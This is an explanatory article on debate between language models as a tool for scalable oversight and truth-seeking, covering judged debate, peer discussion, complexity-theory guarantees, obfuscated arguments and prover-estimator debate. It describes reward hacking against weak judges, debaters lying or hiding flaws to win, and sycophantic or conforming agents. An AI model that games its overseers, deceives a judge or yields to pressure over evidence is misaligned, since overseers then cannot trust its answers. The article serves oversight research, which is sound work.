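# Debate between language models: its use for oversight and truth-seeking, and how social pressure distorts it

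## Two kinds of debate between language models, and what each is for

In debate between language models (programs of the kind behind ChatGPT, which produce text in reply to text), two or more models exchange arguments about a question before anyone settles on an answer. The term covers two different practices. In a *judged debate*, two models argue over an answer and a separate judge gives the verdict. The judge may be a person or another model, and usually knows less than the debaters. In a *peer discussion*, which the literature usually calls multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, with no judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate as a way to train systems whose work people cannot check directly. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through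 Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed peer discussion as a way to get more accurate answers from existing models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) carefully distinguishes the two, which matters because evidence that one works is only weak evidence about the other.

### The supervision problem

Language models learn part of their behaviour from ratings. A model produces an answer, a rater scores it, and training makes the model give more answers like those that scored well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the raters are people, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the rater is another model. Human ratings are expensive and people usually produce them before training, as Elasky and colleagues point out, while machine ratings are brittle and open to exploitation.

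Either way, the score is only as reliable as the rater. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a person can do with them. People can perform some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and a model can learn these by imitation. People cannot perform others, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they go well. They can neither perform nor judge a third kind, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the flaw too subtle to notice. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives an example of this third kind, in which a model writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

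*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) considers systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines the term more generally as the design of protocols by which a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one, so the overseer may itself be a small model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces an older sense, making limited human oversight go as far as possible, to 2016. The older sense concerns a shortage of attention, while the newer one concerns a shortage of ability, and a method can help with one without helping with the other. For example, an AI rater saves human attention, but that alone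 does not make it better at telling good code from bad.

A rater who makes consistent mistakes does more harm than one who makes random ones. If a rater tends to pass code that comes with a confident explanation and tidy comments, training makes the explanations more confident and the comments tidier, while the programs may not improve, or may get worse. This is called *reward hacking*, where a model in training raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the problem is worst when the judge is weaker than the model in training, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for. A weak judge makes more mistakes, and a strong model is better able to find them. Elasky and colleagues note that a judge who passes a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable,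 whereas a judge who fails a right answer only withholds a reward.

Oversight is hard to study when nobody can check the answers, because nobody can tell whether the overseer is right either. Bowman and colleagues address this with a method from the researcher Ajeya Cotra called *sandwiching*. The experimenter picks a task at which the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants supervise the model without expert help, and the experts come in only at the end to grade the outcome. Elasky and colleagues use a similar setup, with a smaller model in place of the participants and an answer key or automatic tests in place of the experts.

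### One program before a judge

In one example, the task is to write a program that reads a list of meetings, each with a start and end time, and reports whether one room is enough for all of them. One model, the *proposer*, submits a program that goes down the list and reports a clash whenever a meeting starts before the one listed just above it ends. The judge, whose job is to decide whether the program is correct, reads it and finds it plausible.

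The other debater is the *critic*, which assesses or attacks the answer that another model has proposed. In the format that Elasky and colleagues use, the critic reads the proposer's program and declares whether it agrees, but does not write a rival program. Here it disagrees because the program will report a clash if the list has a meeting from 11 to 12 followed by one from 9 to 10, although one room is enough for both. In the rebuttals, the proposer answers that the list arrives sorted by start time, so this case can never come up. The critic replies that, according to the task description, the meetings appear in the order people booked them.

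The judge now has a much smaller job than it had at the start. It need not understand the program in general. It has to look up one sentence in the task description and work through a list of two meetings by hand, and having done so it returns the verdict "incorrect". (The debaters may take turns, as in the game of Irving and colleagues, or speak simultaneously in each round and see only the earlier rounds, as in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues.)

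The two versions reward debaters differently. Irving and colleagues make the game zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss. Each debater tries to maximise the probability that the judge picks it, and gets nothing for being right in itself. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, so both can win, for instance when the program is sound and the critic has endorsed it, and both can lose. They don't train any models. Their experiments produce verdicts that could serve as a reward, and they measure how often those verdicts are correct. Bowman and colleagues observe that prompting one model to play both parts can approximate a debate, but that the full protocol needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other.

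To measure what the opponent contributes, researchers need to compare debate with a version that has no opponent. The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody contradicts it. The judge would hear that the meeting program is short and clear and gives the right result on the sample list, all of which may be true. Consultancy is *open* if the model chooses the answer itself. In other versions the experimenter assigns the answer, and the consultant must sometimes defend one it would never have given. Elasky and colleagues avoid assigned answers because forcing a consultant to defend errors makes consultancy artificially weak, which makes debate look better than it is. They also use a simpler baseline than open consultancy, in which the judge sees only the problem and the proposed program. This is the closest of their formats to ordinary RLAIF.

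The hope behind judged debate is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim, and add that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. The meeting program shows why it might hold. The proposer of a faulty program has to make it look right on every possible list, while the critic needs only one list on which it fails. But this example is an easy case, because the flaw fits into two lines, the critic happened to find it, and the judge was able to check it. If any one of these conditions were missing, the outcome would be much less clear. The format also doesn't require honesty. As Bowman and colleagues note, a debater arguing for the wrong answer is under pressure to present the most compelling evidence for it. They consider this an advantage for experiments on debate, since even a normally helpful model will then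 give the judge a capable adversary.

Judged debate has so far been used only in research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

### The same program among peers

The same task and program can illustrate, in outline, the procedure of Du and colleagues. Three copies of one model are asked separately whether the program is correct. Agents A and B answer that it is, while Agent C answers that it is not and gives the list with the 11 o'clock meeting at the top. Each agent then receives the other two answers, including their reasoning, and is asked to update its own. A works through C's list, finds the false clash and changes its answer, and B does the same a round later. If the agents still disagreed at the end, a majority vote would decide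 the answer.

The agents in Du and colleagues' debates receive no reward. The researchers use finished models through their ordinary interface, without training them, and score the final answers afterwards against known solutions. Whether an agent adopts another's answer depends on the text it is given and the habits left by its earlier training. (Du and colleagues remarked in passing that their agents were relatively "agreeable", and suspected that training on instructions or human preferences was the cause.) No agent is assigned to attack an answer, and none loses by giving way, whereas in the zero-sum form of judged debate a debater who gives way loses the game.

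People hope peer discussion will improve answers in two ways, which they often confuse. The first is that errors cancel. If three agents each judge programs correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784), because the vote is wrong only when at least two agents err on the same program. Counting the agents' first answers is enough to get this benefit, without any discussion. The second is that an agent reads a better argument and corrects its mistake, as A did when it read C's list. This does require discussion, and it can lead the group to the right answer even when the majority starts out wrong, which a vote on the first answers cannot do.

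Du and colleagues draw on both to some extent, using short biographies as their example. When several copies of a model make up the date of an appointment, they will often give different dates, so comparing their answers should show which facts are unreliable, and the agents can then drop or correct them. The weakness of this method is that the answers may not be independent. Copies of one model have learned from the same text and may well share mistakes, in which case they will invent the same date. Once the agents have read one another's answers, their later answers are not independent at all.

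### Evidence and pressure

Agent A changed its answer because a list broke the program, but an agent can also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the program. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user, judge or peer because of what they think, not because of the evidence. *Conformity* is adopting a group's answer because the group holds it. Such shifts can happen in either kind of debate. A debater that knows the judge's opinion of the program can argue towards that opinion, and in the peer discussion C may withdraw a good objection because two other agents gave a different answer.

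Social psychologists drew the useful distinctions in the 1950s, from experiments on people. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated a student among six to eight others and had each of them say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who do this task without such pressure err less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects followed the majority in 36.8% of their answers on the rigged trials, although about a quarter of them never did. In interviews afterwards, some who had yielded said they had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others right, which is called *acceptance*. Others said they had gone along so as not to spoil his results, which is an example of *compliance*, or agreeing in public while keeping one's own view. In the same year Deutsch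 and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, separated two influences that were mixed in Asch's experiment: normative influence, which is pressure to meet others' expectations, and informational influence, which is taking what others say as evidence about reality. To weaken normative influence, they put subjects behind partitions and had them press buttons instead of speaking. Over 24 rigged trials, the average number of errors in the majority's direction fell from 7.08 face to face to 5.92 behind the partitions. This was still far more than people make alone, and they concluded that the subjects were also treating the other answers as information. (Some subjects had not understood that they were anonymous, so a little of the normative pressure may have remained.) When they kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the groups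 with the fewest errors, the average rose to 12.47, and seven of the fifteen subjects mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the group. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment in Bern and still found 33% errors, or 25% when they paid for correct answers.

The textbook *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming* ties informational influence to acceptance. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, writes that compliance is likely to show only where the influencing party can observe it, so a practical way to tell acceptance from compliance is to ask again in private. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, apply this test to groups of language models. An agent's *public answer* is the one it gives where the other participants can read it, and its *private answer* is the one it gives in a separate call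 that they never see. The test assumes only that a model's answer might depend on who can read it, not that the model feels embarrassment or obligation. The private answer is still an output, not a direct reading of belief. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, the separate call includes the agent's memory of the recent discussion, so the agent can repeat the group's answer there too without having weighed it.

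A claim's acceptance doesn't show that it is true, because false claims can also persuade. Following the majority isn't always a mistake. If C had good grounds to think A and B were more reliable than itself, their answers would be a fair reason to recheck its list, but not to drop it unchecked. If C did drop it unchecked and all three agents voted "correct", the discussion would end in unanimity, just as it did when A and B gave way to C. Similarly, a judge may side with the proposer because it checked the argument or because the argument fit its existing view. The outcome alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so we need to ask when the exchange provides evidence and when it applies pressure.

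## The judged debate as a game, and why an honest debater should win it

In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner. The judge can simply be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. Training would repeat this over many questions with one model playing both sides (*self-play*, the method behind the strongest Go and chess programs). After training, the user can ask a question and take the opening answer without holding the debate.

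In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. This goes on until one debater has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The debaters never compare beaches or average temperatures. Alice would lose if she switched to Hawaii halfway through, because Bob only has to show that Bali is better than Alaska.

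A full answer to the holiday question would be a tree containing every argument and every possible reply. A debate follows a single path through that tree, and it can be short because each debater steers towards the weakest point in the other's case. Similarly, the best first move in Go depends on an enormous number of possible games, but a novice can count the score at the end of one game between strong players, and the result is some evidence of how good their moves were.

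Irving and colleagues hope that debaters will settle on honesty if lies really are harder to defend than to expose. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and a debater whose lies give the opponent a winning reply would gain by dropping them. Neither debater has to lie, since both may give the same answer. They also hope that self-play will get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained without safety measures. If the models were less capable, developers would have a reason to train them some other way.

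A debater may also answer that the question is too hard to settle. The judge should reward this answer only if the debater defends it successfully, so that it doesn't win every debate. If Alice says that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues admit that trainers could only partly tell whether they were rewarding this answer the right amount. Trainers would notice if debaters gave it all the time, but they might miss a case where Alice should have given it and Bob failed to point that out.

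### A judge who sees six pixels

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the image, but the judge does not. Each debater claims a digit, and they take turns revealing single pixels to the judge, up to four or six in total. They cannot misreport a pixel, but they can choose which ones to show. The experimenters had one debater argue honestly for the true digit and the other lie.

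The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. The debaters were not trained. Before each move, a search program ran 10,000 trial continuations and used the judge itself to predict its response. On each image, the liar tried all nine wrong digits and won if any of them succeeded. In a version that was easier for the liar, it did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

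| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The percentages give the share of images on which the true digit won, and the debate figures are averages over who moves first. The uncommitted version is the closer comparison with the judge alone, because in both the judge chooses among all ten digits. In that version, having opponents pick the pixels added 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. Making the liar commit to a digit added another 14.5 and 25.5 points. Some of this second gain may come from the judge having only two digits to compare, although the liar's nine attempts would tend to reduce it. Irving and colleagues credit the commitment itself. A liar who has named a digit can no longer adapt the lie to the pixels already shown, so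 the honest debater has fewer possible lies to rule out.

The lies that still worked were mostly claims that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only the bright pixels of the pen stroke. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest debater would need to show a dark pixel where the 8 would have a stroke. The honest debater's advantage therefore depended partly on whether the rules let it present its best evidence.

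This experiment tests the game's incentives when play is nearly ideal and the judge lacks information but has nothing difficult to understand. It doesn't show that trained models would find the same moves. Irving and colleagues also tried the game with people, who argued in words about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each player could reveal one pixel. The researchers report that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew how to play, but they base this on informal games and give no counts.

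### How alternating moves help a weak judge

The theoretical argument for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they take to solve. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as n³ for a question of n symbols. If n is 100, n³ is a million steps, which is trivial for a computer, but a program that took 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰, far too many to run.

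H alone can answer the questions in a class called P. If Alice can first give H some evidence x to check, such as a completed sudoku, H can confirm answers in a larger class, NP. The answer to a question q is then "yes" exactly when there is an x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x).

Now let Bob reply with some y. Alice's claim is correct if there is an x such that for every y the judge still accepts, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). H can't check every y, since there may be exponentially many, but it doesn't have to, because Bob is trying to win and will produce a y that defeats Alice if one exists. Each further pair of moves adds another ∃ and ∀ to the condition. When the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these conditions cover all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Solving them may take exponentially many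 steps, since the computer can reuse its memory. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps.

The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because it relies on a textbook result that any such problem can be written as a formula with alternating "there exists" and "for all" conditions, followed by a quick check. If the formula is true, Alice can choose a move at each turn that keeps it true whatever Bob replies, so the final check succeeds. If it is false, Bob always has a reply that keeps it false, so the check fails. The judge runs the check only once, on the moves the debaters made.

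Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many primes lie in a range. Suppose the range is 1 to 16, which contains six primes, and Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many lie in each half, and says four in 1–8 and three in 9–16. Bob knows that the second figure is false and points to it. Alice splits that range into one in 9–12 and two in 13–16, and Bob points to 13–16. She says one in 13–14 and one in 15–16, and he points to 15–16. Asked which of the two numbers is prime, she picks 15. The judge checks that her figures added up at each split and that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. For the numbers up to 2ⁿ, this takes about n splits, whereas listing the numbers would take 2ⁿ entries. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

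Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, or even than P, though nearly all computer scientists believe it is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of unlimited provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981. Irving and colleagues later added the use of such a game in training.

### What the proof takes for granted

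In the prime game, Bob has to know which half contains the false count, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The theorem allows this because it sets no limit on the debaters' computing power. Real debaters have limits, so Alice might split a false claim into parts such that neither of them can tell which part is false (the *obfuscated argument* problem, discussed in its own section below). The debaters also need to be evenly matched, or a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Self-play largely solves this problem, since the same model plays both parts.

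The theorem also concerns optimal play, which no training method guarantees. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to optimal will also be close to honest, but concede that this is far from a solid argument. They warn that training might go wrong if both debaters learn to be honest and then, with no lies to practise on, forget how to expose them. One debater could then go back to lying and win for a while.

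The judge is weak but never wrong about the final step. This is a strong assumption, because the verdict rests on a single path. If a judge believed that 15 was prime, Alice could steer every debate of this kind towards 15. A vote among several judges would help only against errors they don't share. A later section covers how judges' existing beliefs affect their verdicts.

A narrower weakness of the halving method is that it works only for processes without randomness. Suppose Alice is simulating a week of weather, and each simulated hour includes some randomness. She could pick the random outcomes so that every hour looks plausible but the week as a whole is absurd, and Bob would find no single false step. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. They call their complexity arguments only analogies, and they don't expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude that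 supervision need not be what limits a model trained this way.

### One false step in a million

In the prime game, the judge follows the debaters through one split after another, while *cross-examination* goes straight to the disputed step. It is easiest to explain with a circuit, a network of simple gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

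Alice claims that a certain circuit gives 0 for a certain input. She begins by writing down the value of every gate, from the first to the last. Bob then names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs as Alice has written them. The judge reads the number of that gate and looks up three values, the gate's own and those of its two inputs. If the gate is an OR gate with inputs 1 and 0, and Alice has written that it puts out 0, she has made a false step and Bob wins. If the value is right, Alice wins. (Bob may also point to the final gate if Alice has written 1 there, which contradicts her own claim.)

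If the true output is 1, Alice cannot avoid a false step, because if every value she wrote followed from its inputs, they would all be the true values and the last would be 1. She can choose where to hide the error, but she has to commit to all the values before Bob chooses where to look. If the true output is 0, she writes down the true values and Bob has no error to point to.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use this procedure to measure how much a judge must inspect. They define the *debate query complexity* of a function as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict however the dishonest debater plays. Naming one gate out of s takes log₂(s) bits and looking up the values takes three, so a function with a circuit of size s needs at most log₂(s) + 3. A circuit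 with 2²⁰ gates, about a million, needs at most 23 bits, 20 to locate the gate and 3 to check it, and doubling the circuit's size raises that limit by only one bit.

The same paper compares this with an older kind of debate, in which the debaters walk from the final gate back to the input, taking turns to choose which branch to follow. The judge reads every choice, so the number of bits read is at most the depth of the circuit (the number of gates on its longest path) plus one. If the million-gate circuit had a depth of 1,024, the judge could have to read 1,025 bits instead of 23.

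The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues extends this from single circuits to everything that efficient debate can decide. The functions that a judge can decide by inspecting O(log n) bits, at most a constant times log n for an input of n bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an added advice string of polynomial length, which depends on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

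One half of the proof applies cross-examination to the judge's calculation. Any PSPACE problem has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, whose calculation can be written as a circuit of polynomial size. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes out how the judge would reach its verdict, Bob points to a wrong gate, and a new judge checks only that gate. Because the circuit has polynomial size, identifying a gate takes at most a constant times log n bits, which gives the bound. For the converse, a judge who inspects a·log₂(n) bits, choosing each location based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than nᵃ locations. A debate of polynomial length is therefore enough, and the advice can be a table of polynomial size that records everything the judge might do.

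The number of queries can't fall much lower. If the answer may depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must be able to inspect any of them, which takes at least log₂(n) queries. Letting the judge choose at random what to inspect saves at most about three queries.

In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that an input of a million bits takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is somewhat optimistic, because 20 is the minimum for such an input and the upper limit depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If that circuit has n³ gates, their formula gives 63. But 63 bits is still tiny compared with a transcript of 10¹⁸ gates, so the argument still holds.

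A bit is harder to define when the judge is a person reading prose. Everyone agrees on the one-line rule for an OR gate, but no such rule settles whether a paragraph of a legal argument follows from the two before it. A gate also has exactly two inputs, while a sentence may depend on a definition forty pages earlier or on facts that neither debater has mentioned. Counting bits leaves out the time it takes to find these and to learn the vocabulary. Irving and colleagues imagine a mathematical proof thousands of pages long in which the debaters dispute Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the judge doesn't know most of the words in it. They suggest that the debaters could narrow the dispute to one inference so simple that its logical form settles it. They say experiments are needed to find out whether people are good at checking inferences between terms they don't understand.

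The number of bits inspected also doesn't measure the transcript's length or the work the debaters did to produce it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether inspecting a logarithmic number of bits is still enough when debaters have limited computing power, when the judge is itself a language model whose workings the debaters cannot see, or when some steps require asking people about their values.

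### Debaters with limited computing power

For a circuit of a million gates, the debaters need no special computing power, since each can run the circuit once. For PSPACE problems, however, an honest debater may need an exponential amount of computation to know which step is false. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) look for "doubly efficient" debates, in which the honest debaters work in polynomial time, the judge does far less work than they do, and the honest side wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

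They also treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that takes a question such as "does this study have a clear flaw?" and returns an answer, whereas the judge in the 2018 theorem is a program that anyone can analyse. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict people's answers. Only the judge's queries go to real people, so the number of these queries measures the human effort required.

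The black box also helps explain why an opponent is useful. Shamir's 1992 theorem shows that a single prover of unlimited power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem, without an opponent. But that result fails in general when some steps of the computation consult a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover efficient verification by making two provers compete.

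If people always give the same answer to the same question, the debaters need only cross-examination. Alice writes out her computation of T steps, Bob runs it too and names a false step, and the judge checks that step. The debaters do work of order T log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The motivating example is a model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Having experts read every draft in full during training would be too expensive, but a debate could give feedback on a whole contract by showing a rater a small, fixed number of its sentences.

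People do not always give the same answer, so in the second version of the protocol Alice states a probability at each step, such as a three-in-four chance that a rater would call a given study flawed. This brings back the weather problem, because she could then pick whichever outcomes suited her. To prevent this, each debater supplies a number without seeing the other's, and the sum of the two decides the outcome. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other cannot influence the outcome. If Bob thinks a stated probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge puts that one question to several raters. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a review of research on caffeine and learning, Alice wins if close to three quarters of the raters call the study flawed.

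Tiny errors in many of these probabilities could still add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore depends on a number K, which measures how much the final answer can shift when the probabilities of the individual judgements shift slightly. The number of human judgements grows with K², so it stays constant as the task gets longer if K does. But K can grow with the length of the task in the worst case, and then the method saves no human effort. Under these conditions, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 whatever Bob does, and a false one with probability at most 2/5 whatever Alice does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between these probabilities.

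A constant number of human judgements can still be large. With K = 1, the figures in the published protocol give about 20 million judgements on the one disputed step (192 × 150² × ln 100). The theorem is about how the number of judgements grows, not its size, so a practical version may need far fewer, but the proof doesn't show how few would be enough.

The guarantee for debaters with limited computing power requires Alice to write out her whole argument in a form that people could check, given enough time. She therefore can't count the primes up to 2ⁿ directly, since that would need a line for every number. For software, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the debater who wrote the code would have to document how and why every piece of it works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a debate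 that splits claims into smaller claims, as the prime game does, Alice would write out only the parts that Bob disputed.

People could in principle check the whole argument, so the opponent here saves them from having to read all of it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives a related result, in which a debate with an efficient honest opponent can be replaced by an argument from a single prover with the same guarantees.

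The 2023 theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may overestimate the debaters' abilities. The theorems do not cover an oracle that gives wrong answers to some questions. A very capable model might also reach a correct answer in a way that cannot be written out as an argument short enough for people to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended by asking whether some other protocol could handle such answers and still give the honest debater a strategy it has enough compute to carry out.

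## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find, and a protocol that allows for them

Doubly-efficient debate can't be used when the full argument is too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this can happen even when a model reaches the answer quickly.

*Recursive debate* lets the debaters avoid writing out the full argument. As in the prime-counting game, Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob challenges one of them, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to decide. If every claim splits into ten subclaims and the debate goes six levels deep, the judge looks at only one of the full argument's million endpoints.

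This works only if Bob knows which subclaim to challenge. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, so both know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Bob has to choose a range at random, and Alice divides it again. By the time they reach a range that the judge can check, it almost certainly contains no factor, and Alice wins.

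This is the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which neither debater can find the false step. Barnes and Christiano used the same number to illustrate it in *Debate update* (2020), but they didn't expect this case to defeat debate, because Bob could prove that the fast test is reliable, and a judge might see that his proof is much easier to check than a search for factors. They were more worried by arguments they had seen in debates between people, where the two sides looked alike.

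### Debates between people about physics

The debates began at OpenAI in 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how two people who understood a physics problem stood in for the models, one arguing honestly and the other defending a wrong answer. The judge did not know the physics and had at most ten minutes to read the debate. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, because they were looking for a clear advantage for honesty rather than a small improvement over a baseline.

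Free-form debates fell short of this, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, or pretend not to understand it. The researchers therefore made the debates recursive, with short arguments of two to four claims, and let the last round decide the winner. The dishonest debater then exploited ambiguity. In an iceberg problem, "the iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice together with the air trapped in it, or to the ice alone, and the debater switched meanings depending on which claim was under attack. To stop this, the rules allowed the honest debater to question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which could not know where the attack would come. (For human debaters, one proposed substitute was a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.)

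None of these repairs prevented obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they studied. The honest debater had solved the problem and knew the other answer was wrong, but could only reply that each step had a small chance of being the faulty one. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the argument contained the mistake, and the only easy way to find it was to read every claim.

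A judge can't simply reject obfuscated arguments, because honest ones may look the same. One honest physics argument already had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole. The largest disagreement at its endpoints was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, so the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. The dishonest debater could also complain, just as the honest one would, that the argument contained a mistake nobody could locate. If the judge accepts this complaint, long arguments will be rejected even when they are true, but ignoring it means accepting obfuscated arguments that are false.

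A debater can make an obfuscated argument without knowing more than the opponent. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false conclusion F, Alice picks a statement P that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both that P is true and that P implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If P is true, it can't imply something false, and if P is false, the first claim is false. She can split each claim again using a new statement, and exactly one of the resulting claims is still false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and neither Alice nor her opponent knows which.

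The evidence from the physics debates is limited. Barnes and Christiano don't report how many debates there were or how often the judges were right. In reply to a comment on their post, they wrote that they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They showed that skilled people can construct such arguments in ordinary language, but not how often the arguments win.

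They nevertheless concluded that they had been too optimistic about debate. If the debaters can only do a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only answers to problems in a class called MA, which have complete proofs of polynomial length that the judge can check with the help of random choices. As far as anyone knows, MA is much smaller than PSPACE, the class in the 2018 theorem. In practice, they thought, a judge could trust an argument if it was small enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough to be right unless many of its steps were wrong. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still listed obfuscated arguments among the remaining problems with debate.

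### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in June 2025 and revised in July 2026, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. (*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) was also written with this protocol in mind.) Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and splits claims into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to state how probable the claims are.

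Alice first answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol then randomly draws yes or no, using Bob's probability for yes. Alice receives a small reward if the draw matches her answer, so at this stage she does well if Bob agrees with her.

In each round, Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims. Bob then gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. The protocol uses these probabilities to randomly mark each subclaim true or false, then checks whether the current claim would hold given those answers. This tests whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other. If he gave the claim 30% but his subclaim probabilities imply 80%, then on average Alice gains if she called the 30% too low and loses if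 she called it too high. She then picks the subclaim whose probability she thinks is furthest off, and it becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the consistency test. Suppose Bob gave the final subclaim a probability of 0.7 and Alice called this too low. If the human judge finds the subclaim true, Alice gains 0.3, and if the judge finds it false, she loses 0.7. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice produces the material for this check without the context of the debate, so she can't tailor it to the route the debate took. The rewards grow by a fixed factor each round, so the last round counts most.

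In ordinary recursive debate, Bob loses if he can't point to the false subclaim. In this protocol, Alice has to point to an error in Bob's probabilities, so if neither can find the flaw, that counts against her.

### One false subclaim among a hundred

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alice makes a claim that is true only if all 100 of its subclaims are true. One subclaim is false, and neither debater knows which. After one split, a person can judge any subclaim directly.

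Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. He states that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so every subclaim gets a probability of 0.99. He has to state this as a joint judgement, because if he treated the subclaims as independent, they would all be true with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and Alice could gain by pointing out that this contradicts his 0.

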